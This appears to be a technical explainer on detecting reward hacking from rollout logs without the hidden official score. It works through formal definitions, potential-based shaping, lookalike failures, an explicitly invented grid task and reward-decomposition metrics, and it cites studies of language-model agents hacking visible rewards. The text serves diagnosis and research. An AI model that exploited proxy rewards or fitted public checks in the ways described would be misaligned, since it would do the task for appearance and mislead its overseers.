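# Diagnosing reward hacking from rollout trajectories without access to the official reward

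## The official reward, the training reward and what a rollout records

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Someone has to write the rule that computes the reward, and the rule seldom captures everything they wanted. A program in training sometimes finds ways to get reward that do nothing for the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. Scoring the behaviour on the real goal and comparing that score with the reward would reveal this, but often the score is secret, too expensive to obtain, or not defined in writing. A diagnosis then has to start from the record of what the program did at each step, which parts of the reward rule gave reward, and how often.

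### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a simulated robot's floor, a grid of cells or a code repository. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course describes a loop in which the agent gets an observation of the environment's state at every step and chooses an action, and the environment changes and returns a reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. It may fix one action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. OpenAI uses "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms for the sequence of states and actions, but a rollout useful for diagnosis also includes the rewards and the events.

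The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

Many algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The undiscounted sum is more convenient for reading a log, because a given reward counts the same at step 3 as at step 90.

The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and a complete response as the episode. The reward typically arrives only at the end.

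Most hand-written training rewards are sums of several terms, called reward components. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, combines forward speed with a bonus for staying alive and subtracts a penalty for control effort. Because the reward at each step is the sum of its components, the return is the sum of each component's total over the episode.

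The agent learns from the training reward, and the official reward is the final score for the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates the two in a set of small grid environments, each with a visible reward function R and a performance function R* that the agent never observes. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal cell. The visible reward gives 50 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for every step. The performance function also subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner, where the agent can no longer move it back. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran these environments with language models as the agents and found a mean visible reward of 32.32 on the box task and a mean hidden reward of 22.82. If the rerun kept the original penalties, this gap of 9.5 means that the agents cornered the box in at least nine episodes out of ten,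 which the visible reward alone would not show.

### Shaping

An agent rewarded only for success may never receive any reward. Wang and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes on an 8-by-8 version of DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents rewarded only for success succeeded in 2.3% of the last 100 episodes. Agents given hand-written bonuses for the intermediate steps, a technique called shaping, succeeded in all 100.

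Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent's bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ is a function that assigns every state a number, higher for states nearer the goal. When γ = 1, the bonuses cancel over any path that returns to its starting state, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

Everyday shaping is cruder. Wang and colleagues' example of a typical bonus is +0.2 for picking up a key. The agent loses nothing when it puts the key down, so it can collect the bonus repeatedly unless the designer limits it to once per episode. Even a one-time bonus can change which trajectories the reward favours. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve but not how to achieve it. Shaping deliberately departs from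 this advice by rewarding a particular route so that the agent learns faster. Designers seem aware that they often get rewards wrong. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal.

### Why the official reward may be out of reach

An evaluator may withhold the score deliberately, since an agent can learn to fit any check it can query. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on design work in code repositories with the official score hidden. The agent sees the instruction, the repository and its budget, while the graders run on a separate service it cannot reach. The agent can also run a looser public check that covers a rotating subset of the metrics. The trainers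 watch the gap between the public and hidden scores, and a widening gap means the policy is fitting the public check.

In that project, the trainers have access to the hidden score, as do the researchers who run the gridworlds, but the agent does not. Diagnosis is harder when the person or program doing it (the diagnoser) also lacks access to the score.

An official reward that takes too long to compute can be as inaccessible as a secret one. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to improve the training algorithm in a research repository. The agent has four hours on one processor and can check a proxy metric that takes little compute as often as it likes. For most of the tasks, the official metric requires a fresh training run of up to twelve hours, three times as long as the agent has to work.

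Sometimes nobody has written the official reward down. Leike and colleagues remark that outside their toy environments R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that the designer has no access to it either. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points to human preferences, which are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and to properties such as truthfulness and safety, which are hard to define with a simple algorithm.

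### Degrees of access

A diagnoser with no access never receives an official score, even after its work is done. *Reward Engine* (2026), which builds checks for the output of tool-using language models, follows this restriction by design, so the process that writes the checks has no access to hidden answers or grading output. The experimenters use the benchmark's grader to evaluate the method. They test whether the checks rank outputs in the same order as the grader does, and they record the scores and pass rates of the method's final outputs.

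Access to the official reward only at the end is a little better. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent hands over its source code, and an evaluator that the organisers fixed in advance scores the result once the agent can no longer change anything. A diagnoser in the same position would learn whether its verdict was right, but too late to use the answer in reaching it. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the proxy metric draws on the same body of data as the final evaluation, so they guarantee only that the agent never queries the deciding metric.

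A diagnoser may instead have a success flag without the score. In DoorKey, according to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for success and 0 for failure. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 10 steps scores 0.91 and one that arrives after 90 scores 0.19, but the flag is "success" for both. A flag still provides a lot of information. Wang and colleagues' DoorKey diagnostics rely on a success rate that the environment supplies, so they use more information than a diagnoser with no access would have. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) studies a similarly limited signal, with agents on grid tasks learning from one-bit warnings of danger instead of the hidden reward.

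Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, could query its fitness function, the true measure of the task, for every candidate reward. The model then received both the fitness values and the values of the individual reward components over the course of training. Ma and colleagues argue that the component values were needed because a fitness score alone doesn't show why a reward works or fails. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that this feedback also depends on a fitness function. Eureka's good results are therefore weak evidence about how useful component values are without an official score.

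### What a useful log holds

Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments, already supplies most of the raw material. As the Farama Foundation's *Env* page explains, every step returns an observation, a reward, two flags for the end of the episode and a dictionary of extra information. The dictionary may contain performance metrics, variables that the agent cannot observe, and the individual terms that add up to the reward. These extras are optional. If the log keeps only the total, the diagnoser can recover the terms only by running the reward code again over the stored states. A log that supports a diagnosis holds at least:

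- the policy checkpoint, the random seed and the version of the reward code behind each episode;
- the state and the action at each step, including whatever the reward code reads, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying;
- the value of every reward component at each step, next to the total;
- events with their step numbers, such as a key pick-up or a door opening;
- the step at which the episode ended, and why.

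The last entry is easy to misread because termination alone does not establish success. Gymnasium distinguishes an episode that reached a terminal state from one that hit a time limit, but the terminal state may be the goal or a pool of lava.

Column names can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) has language-model agents search for good reward functions. Its instructions define the logged value of the designed reward as the quantity the policy optimised, separate from the formula used to evaluate each candidate. If a log has a single column headed "reward", the diagnoser has to guess which of the two it contains.

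Many diagnosers have less information. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors that are given the prompts, the model's outputs, the training steps, the grading rubrics and the aggregate score, but no breakdown of the reward. A detector can use this log to detect that the score rises while the answers get worse, but the log does not show which component of the reward raised the score.

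For agents that work on software, some of the evidence lies outside the rollout. *BenchShield* (2026) sorts the evidence by what each source can establish. The transcript shows what the agent tried, and the grader's source code shows whether the attempt could have affected the grade. The record of the outcome shows whether it did, and the task's configuration shows whether the environment left an opening for it.

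### An invented example

The following task is an invention, numbers included, and small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in one of two rooms on a grid. It has up to 100 steps to take a key, open a door, enter the far room and stop on a marked square. The episode ends when the agent stops or when the steps run out. The training reward has four components:

- 0.02 for every forward move;
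- 0.2 for every pick-up of the key;
- 0.3 for opening the door, once per episode;
- 1.0 for entering the far room, once per episode.

The hidden official score is 1 if the agent stops on the marked square and 0 otherwise. The agent can put the key down, and the pick-up component gives the reward again each time the agent picks the key back up.

In one of the DoorKey experiments by Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote a reward function with the same forward-move component, 0.02 per step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

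The table gives results over 100 episodes for each of three policies. Forward moves, pick-ups and return are averages per episode.

| Policy | Forward moves | Key pick-ups | Episodes with door opened | Episodes with far room entered | Training return | Official score (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 6 | 20 | 5 | 2.910 | 4% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 96 | 95 | 1.838 | 93% |
| C | 25 | 1 | 99 | 98 | 1.977 | 10% |

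The returns follow from the other columns. Policy A earns 80 × 0.02 = 1.6 from walking and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 from the key. The door adds 0.3 in a fifth of the episodes, or 0.06 on average, and the far room adds 0.05, for a total of 2.91. The same sum for policy B is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.288 + 0.95 = 1.838, and for policy C it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.297 + 0.98 = 1.977.

Policy A spends most of its time walking around and picking the key up again, and rarely gets through the door. Policy B completes the task. Policy C fetches the key, opens the door and enters the far room, but in most episodes it stops just inside the door, before reaching the square. By training return, A ranks first, C second and B last, the reverse of the official order.

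The diagnoser never sees the official column and cannot rebuild it from the agent's last position, because the log does not include the position of the marked square. The diagnoser has only the training return and the four counts beside it, which are almost the same for B and C.

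## Reward hacking, shaping-goal mismatch and failures that resemble them

The standard formal definition of reward hacking is based on reversals like the one in the invented example, where policy A has a higher training return than policy B but a lower official score.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that stands in for it during training. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

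J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable relative to a set of policies if changing from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Changing from B to A raises the training return from 1.838 to 2.910 and lowers the official score from 93% to 4%, so the training reward is hackable relative to any set that includes both. Changing from B to C also raises the return, to 1.977, and lowers the score, to 10%.

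Discounting can change the ranking. Skalse and colleagues define the return with a discount factor, whereas the figures above are plain sums. Suppose A's 2.91 arrives evenly over 100 steps, while B spreads its forward moves over 30 steps, picks up the key at step 10, opens the door at step 20 and enters the far room at step 25. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 1.84 for A and 1.50 for B, so the reversal remains. With γ = 0.95, it is about 0.58 for A and 0.70 for B, so training favours B even though A is well ahead on the plain totals in the log. A diagnoser therefore needs to know which γ the training used before relying much on a ranking by plain totals.

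The definition doesn't require the agent to find the best policy under the proxy, and Policy A is far from the best. If picking up the key and putting it down take one step each, an agent that did nothing else for 90 steps would earn 9 under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues chose a definition that covers any two policies because training often settles on a mediocre policy and can later jump to a very different one.

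This makes the definition strict. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy identically. Over a smaller set, two rewards can be unhackable without meeting either condition. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no combination that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth less to the owner. Counting only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

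Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive, and that a definition should state how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises their alternative, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to practitioners' concerns because it no longer counts a harmless reversal between two poor policies. However, it requires choosing a reference policy, and both definitions include the true return. A diagnoser without the official score can measure the proxy side of either inequality but has to estimate the true-reward side from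 substitutes.

### A flaw in the reward and its exploitation

Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, so it can hold before anyone has trained an agent. Shaping-goal mismatch is also a property of the reward, and means that the shaping terms rank some behaviour above behaviour that serves the goal better. Hacking is behaviour that exploits such a flaw. Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction in their survey of large models. They use "misspecification" whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's ranking, and "hacking" when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the objective.

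Reviewers can find a mismatch by reading the reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published rewards for self-driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. Each added shaping term gives reviewers more to check because, as Yang and colleagues note, it is something new that the policy could exploit.

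A policy may never exploit a flaw in its reward. In the invented example, B could collect the key bonus repeatedly but picks up the key only once. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and co-authors deliberately built proxy rewards for several environments and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings, so a flaw in the reward code is weak evidence that the agent exploits it. An unused flaw can still matter later in training. Pan and co-authors' experiments and an earlier study of Atari games include runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps rising. A clean set of rollouts from one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

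### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one family of shaping terms cannot introduce this kind of mismatch: the bonuses F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) described earlier. Researchers call Φ the potential. The proof amounts to adding up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

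[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last terms. If Φ is zero in terminal states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't control its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only the best one, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The shaped and unshaped rewards are therefore not a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' terms.

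The condition on terminal states is necessary because each bonus subtracts the potential that the previous bonus added. No bonus follows the last step of an episode, so an agent that finished in a state with a high potential would keep what the last bonus added. Time limits leave a small remainder for the same reason. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that this remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential in their grid tasks, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps.

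Single steps of a cycle can earn positive shaping bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the cycle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

In the invented task, the designer could replace the key bonus with a potential of 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of every episode. With γ = 1, the agent would gain 0.2 for picking up the key and lose 0.2 for putting it down, so the component would sum to zero for every policy. The returns would become 1.71 for A, 1.638 for B and 1.777 for C. Policy A would still rank above B because the reward for forward moves isn't potential-based either, so walking in a loop adds to the return. Without that reward, the returns would be 0.11 for A, 1.238 for B and 1.277 for C.

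Policy C would still rank above B. The largest component rewards entering the far room, which C does slightly more often, but the official score depends on the marked square. No choice of potential can fix this, because potential-based shaping preserves how the reward it is added to ranks policies, even when that reward is wrong.

The guarantee can also weaken in practice. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, uses a potential-based intermediate reward, but it normalises rewards across groups of responses and only approximates the value of each state. The paper therefore presents the theorem as an argument for the design and claims no guarantee for the whole training procedure.

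### What goes wrong without the potential form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment's dynamics or its underlying reward, no other kind of bonus on transitions can guarantee that the best policy will stay the best. Such a bonus may be harmless in a given task, but the designer has to check.

In the classic failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). It earned reward on the part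 of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with a row of states that has the goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The pair gives 1, so the agent can repeat it until it has collected more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each state to the right, the step back also loses 3, and the pair gives −2, as it did before shaping.

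Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the bicycle problem in modern grid tasks. They gave agents a bonus for increases in potential and no penalty for decreases, and none of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. By their calculation, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells gives a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Current benchmarks often avoid this problem. For example, the distance reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks is proportional to the change in distance since the previous step, so moving away cancels the reward for moving the same distance closer.

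### Failures that look like hacking

An agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with exploiting its reward, and some of these failures produce logs similar to those from reward hacking. The table lists five.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What the log tends to show | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping too weak to guide | The bonuses are too small or too rare to affect learning | Low return from every component; behaviour close to random throughout training | Failure to explore |
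| Reward term that misreads the environment | The reward code tests for the wrong condition | A component at zero although its event occurs, or above zero when it does not | Weak shaping or hacking |
| Failure to explore | The agent never reaches the states where the useful components apply | Few distinct positions; early events but no later ones | Weak shaping |
| Bug in the environment | The simulator breaks its own rules | Impossible positions or speeds; a sudden jump in return; an event that never follows the right action | Hacking or failure to explore |
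| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions | Normal episodes in familiar layouts; purposeful movement to the wrong place in new ones | Hacking or failure to explore |

Weak shaping and failure to explore are hard to separate because both produce low returns and few events. Wang and colleagues, who classified the faults in rewards written by language models, found that weak shaping was rarer than the other types of fault and harder to identify reliably. One way to tell the two apart is to write out a trajectory that solves the task and run the reward code over it. If the bonuses along it are tiny, the shaping is too weak, but if they are substantial, the agent never got far enough to receive them.

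Sometimes the shaping itself causes the failure to explore. A potential based on straight-line distance can draw an agent against a wall when the only opening is elsewhere. The distance to the goal then falls early in the episode and levels off, and the agent's positions cluster along the wall. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential wastes exploration and slows learning but leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested agents on a grid with a line of lava across it. Compared with no shaping, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while a straight-line potential made no detectable difference.

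A misread environment can resemble either weak shaping or hacking, depending on the direction of the error. Suppose the reward component for the key in the invented task tests whether the agent is facing the key, when the designer meant to test whether the agent is carrying it. The log would contain key rewards at steps where the agent holds nothing, and the diagnoser can see this mismatch without any official score. If the agent then learns to stand in front of the key, both labels apply, because the coding error has led to hacking.

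Bugs in the environment can also overlap with hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention a policy for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. A return far outside the usual range is a reason to inspect the physics before blaming the reward terms. Other bugs give the agent nothing to exploit. If a door fails to open with the right key, the log will contain many correct attempts and no openings, whereas an agent that has failed to explore will seldom try the key in the door.

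Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" for reward hacking, but the training reward usually distinguishes the two. If the door is in the east wall in every training layout, an agent can learn to carry the key east, and its training episodes will look perfect. In a new layout with the door in the north wall, it still carries the key east, and the door and far-room components of the reward fall to zero. An agent that hacks its reward keeps earning a high training return while it fails. Someone who sees only the misgeneralising agent's training layouts would find nothing wrong, and someone who sees only the new layouts might suspect poor exploration.

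Even a correct potential can produce a log that looks like hacking. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, although the shaping was potential-based. The potential was the negative of the remaining path length, scaled to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at the start gets 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 at every step, or 3.24 over 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets a total of about 2.0, including the task reward. A diagnoser who adds up these undiscounted rewards would conclude that the shaping favours idling. With discounting, however, the successful agent earns about 1.8 and the idle one about 0.96. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether the 0.01 per step had caused the loops by shifting the potential so that standing still carried a small penalty. The loops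 persisted, so the per-step bonus alone cannot explain them.

### Early shaping reward followed by success

What counts as hacking is least clear early in training. Suppose that at an early checkpoint in the invented task, the agent averages 50 forward moves and 2 key pick-ups per episode, opens the door in 20% of episodes and enters the far room in 5%. Its return is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 1.51, nearly all from walking and picking up the key, and its official score is 4%. The agent collects training reward but almost never completes the task, which on a literal reading is hacking.

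That reading would count against nearly every successful use of shaping, because shaping is meant to provide reward before the agent can succeed. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from suitable estimates of each action's value. The early bonuses work like a first guess, which experience then corrects. The proof does not cover the bonuses in the invented task, but it shows that a high shaping reward before the first success can be harmless.

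The verdict therefore depends on which policy the agent ends up with. If it ends up with policy B, the return rises from 1.51 to 1.838 and the official score from 4% to 93%, so the change is an improvement under both rewards. If it ends up with policy A, the return nearly doubles but the official score stays at 4%. The diagnoser cannot see the official scores, but pick-ups and door openings also change differently in the two cases. With B, pick-ups fall from 2 to 1 and door openings rise from 20% to 96%. With A, pick-ups rise to 6 and door openings stay at 20%.

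A run that passed through A and then settled at B would be more surprising, because the agent would have given up 1.07 of undiscounted return. The designer may have reduced the bonuses partway through the run, or the algorithm may discount heavily enough to favour B, as in the earlier calculation with γ = 0.95.

The trend in the counts does not distinguish policy C from policy B. During training towards C, pick-ups fall to 1, door openings rise to 99% and the agent enters the far room in 98% of episodes, almost exactly as in training towards B. But the official score rises only from 4% to 10%. A diagnoser who cleared the early checkpoint because the agent later opened doors and reached the far room would also clear C.

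## Attributing the return to reward components

The counts of pick-ups and door openings distinguish policy A from policy B, but they do not show how much each event contributes to the return. The diagnoser can calculate this if the log records the value of every reward component at each step.

### The contribution ratio

The contribution ratio of a reward component is its mean return divided by the mean total return. If Rᵢ is the sum of component i over an episode and R is the sum of all the components, then

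cᵢ = mean(Rᵢ) / mean(R)

where both means cover the same episodes. The ratios of all the components add up to 1. In the invented example, policy A earns 1.6 of its 2.91 from forward moves, which gives that component a ratio of 55.0%.

| Component | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward moves | 55.0% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
| Key pick-ups | 41.2% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Door opened | 2.1% | 15.7% | 15.0% |
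| Far room entered | 1.7% | 51.7% | 49.6% |

Policy A gets 96% of its return from walking and picking up the key, both of which it can repeat until the steps run out without getting closer to the marked square. Policy B gets 67% from opening the door and entering the far room, each of which is rewarded only once. This contrast is a good reason to suspect A of reward hacking. But the diagnoser has to know the task to judge that entering the far room is closer to success than a forward move, because the percentages are calculated the same way for all four components.

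Reading the reward code would not reveal these shares, because they also depend on how often each event happens. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with a reward of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent without extra weighting concentrated on normal pills, despite their low reward, because the maze contains so many. In the invented task, the reward for the far room is 50 times that for a forward move, yet A earns 32 times as much from walking as from the far room.

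The ratios are no more useful than the counts for policy C, whose shares are all within four percentage points of B's. They also work badly for the early checkpoint from the earlier example, which looks much like A because it gets 93% of its return from walking and the key, although the agent may still learn to complete the task. Splitting the change in return between two checkpoints by component is more useful. If the early agent turns into A, its return rises by 1.40, with 0.6 from walking and 0.8 from the key. If it turns into B, its return rises by only 0.328, because the door adds 0.228 and the far room 0.9, while walking and the key together lose 0.8.

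A component's share of the return depends on whether the per-episode shares are averaged or the component's mean is divided by the mean return. Suppose walking supplies all of a return of 0.1 in one episode and 0.4 of a return of 2.0 in another. The per-episode shares average 60%, but walking supplied only 0.5 of the combined 2.1, or 24%. Dividing the means avoids giving an episode with a tiny return as much weight as one with a large return. Discounting also changes the shares. With the timings assumed earlier for B and γ = 0.95, the far room's share falls from 52% to about 38%, because the agent gets there late, and the share of forward moves rises from 22% to 30%.

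### Penalties, constants and potentials

Contribution ratios become hard to interpret when some components are negative. Suppose an agent averages +5 from one component, −4.5 from a penalty and +0.1 from a third component. The total is 0.6, so the first component has a ratio of 833% and the penalty −750%. If the penalty grows to −5.2, the total becomes −0.1 and the first component's ratio changes from 833% to −5,000%, although that component still averages +5.

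Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is more stable. That sum is 9.6 in the original case, which gives the first component 52%, the penalty 47% and the third component 1%. With the larger penalty, the first component's share falls only to 49%. Absolute shares do not distinguish rewards from penalties, so the diagnoser should list each component's sign next to its share.

A constant reward causes a different problem. Suppose every episode includes a survival bonus of 10 and a task reward that is 0 or 1 equally often. The bonus makes up 95% of the average return of 10.5, but it accounts for none of the difference in return between episodes. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) lists a constant bonus for staying alive among the reward components of five standard simulated robots.

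The remedy is to divide up the variation in the return instead of its average. The covariance share of component i is

vᵢ = Cov(Rᵢ, R) / Var(R)

These shares also add up to 1, because the covariances of the components with the total sum to the variance of the total. In the example, the survival bonus has a covariance share of 0 and the task reward has a share of 1. For a robot that can fall over, the survival bonus would usually have a positive share, since an episode that ends early earns less of it. This is reasonable, because staying upright does separate good episodes from bad ones in that case.

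The covariance share can miss a hack that occurs in every episode. If policy A picked up the key exactly six times in every episode, the key component would never vary and its covariance share would be zero, even though it supplies 41% of the return. Pooling episodes from different policies or checkpoints helps. If every episode of A and B matched its policy's averages and the diagnoser pooled equal numbers of both, the covariance shares would be 112% for forward moves, 93% for the key, −21% for the door and −84% for the far room. The negative shares mean that the agent gets through the door less often in the episodes with the higher return. For a diagnoser who knows what the door is for, this is a stronger warning than A's contribution ratios alone.

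Potential-based shaping can supply much of the return without changing which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the invented task adds a potential that is −3 wherever the agent starts and 0 at the end of every episode. With γ = 1, the shaping adds 3 to the return of every episode. The shaping term's contribution ratio would be 51% for A, 62% for B and 60% for C, and the three policies would rank the same as before.

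The covariance share of this shaping is zero only because the starting potential never varies. If the agent started further from the goal in some episodes, the shaping total would vary too, and its covariance share could be far from zero even though the agent doesn't control where it starts. Summing absolute values over steps would be worse. With the potential-based version of the key bonus described earlier, A would gain 0.2 six times and lose 0.2 six times. The absolute amounts add up to 2.4, or 58% of the absolute total for all components, even though the component's actual sum is zero.

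### From shares of the return to decisions

Both ratios describe reward that the agent has already collected. An agent's choices depend on how much it expects from one action compared with another, and researchers usually express this with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of components, the Q-function is the same weighted sum:

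Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i in the reward, and Qᵢ is the expected discounted return from that component alone. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the identity using the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The identity holds only if every Qᵢ describes the same policy.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use these component Q-functions to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. They subtract the second action's component values from the first's and plot the differences as a bar chart, with one bar per component. When there are many bars, they find the smallest set of positive differences that outweighs all the negative ones, then the smallest set of negative differences that makes every member of the first set necessary.

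For example, suppose an agent in the invented task stands at the locked door with the key in its hand, and prefers putting the key down to opening the door. The differences might be +0.5 for the key, +0.4 for forward moves, −0.2 for the door and −0.6 for the far room. The negative differences total 0.8, which the key alone doesn't outweigh. The key and the forward moves together total 0.9, so both belong in the explanation. Without the forward moves, the positive side would be 0.5, which the far room's −0.6 outweighs on its own, so the explanation leaves out the door. The resulting explanation is that the agent prefers more pick-ups and more walking to entering the far room, which is a clear description of reward hacking.

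The requirement that all the component values describe one policy is easy to violate. For example, an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each component's values as if the agent would pursue that component alone from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this method in a grid world with gold and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. The agent stopped in the cell directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. In its component values, every action that kept the episode going appeared to lead to both the gold and the treasure, because the gold values included a detour that the agent never made. The researchers' own method updates every component's values using the action with the highest summed value. They prove that its estimates converge to the correct component values when a table can hold all the states.

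Comparing actions also solves the problem with potentials. The bonuses from an exact potential telescope, so its component value is the same for every action and its bar in the chart has zero height.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing, with additional shaping terms for its speed, angle, leg contact and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping almost entirely determined the decisions of two of their agents. Even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the agents fired the engine mainly because of the speed and distance terms. Shaping from an exact potential would have had no such effect, so either the shaping did influence the agents' choices or the learned values were inaccurate. Both agents still learned to land safely and consistently, which shows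 that shaping can dominate an agent's decisions without any reward hacking.

User studies suggest that reward bars help people understand agents, but not reliably enough to find every fault. Septon and colleagues asked participants to work out what several agents prioritised, and found that bars helped more than a summary of the agents' most important moments. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people without AI training on a small strategy game. Participants who saw the bars described the agent significantly better than those who did not. However, only participants who saw both the bars and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that affect each estimate, did significantly better than a control group that saw neither.

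The agent in that game wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The error arose because its training method estimated the value of a policy that still made random moves, which the finished agent no longer made. Only eight participants noticed the problem. All eight had seen the bars, but most people who had seen the bars missed it. A diagnoser with a component log can find such errors more easily by comparing the predicted penalties with those that occurred.

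### Value decomposition and the influence metric

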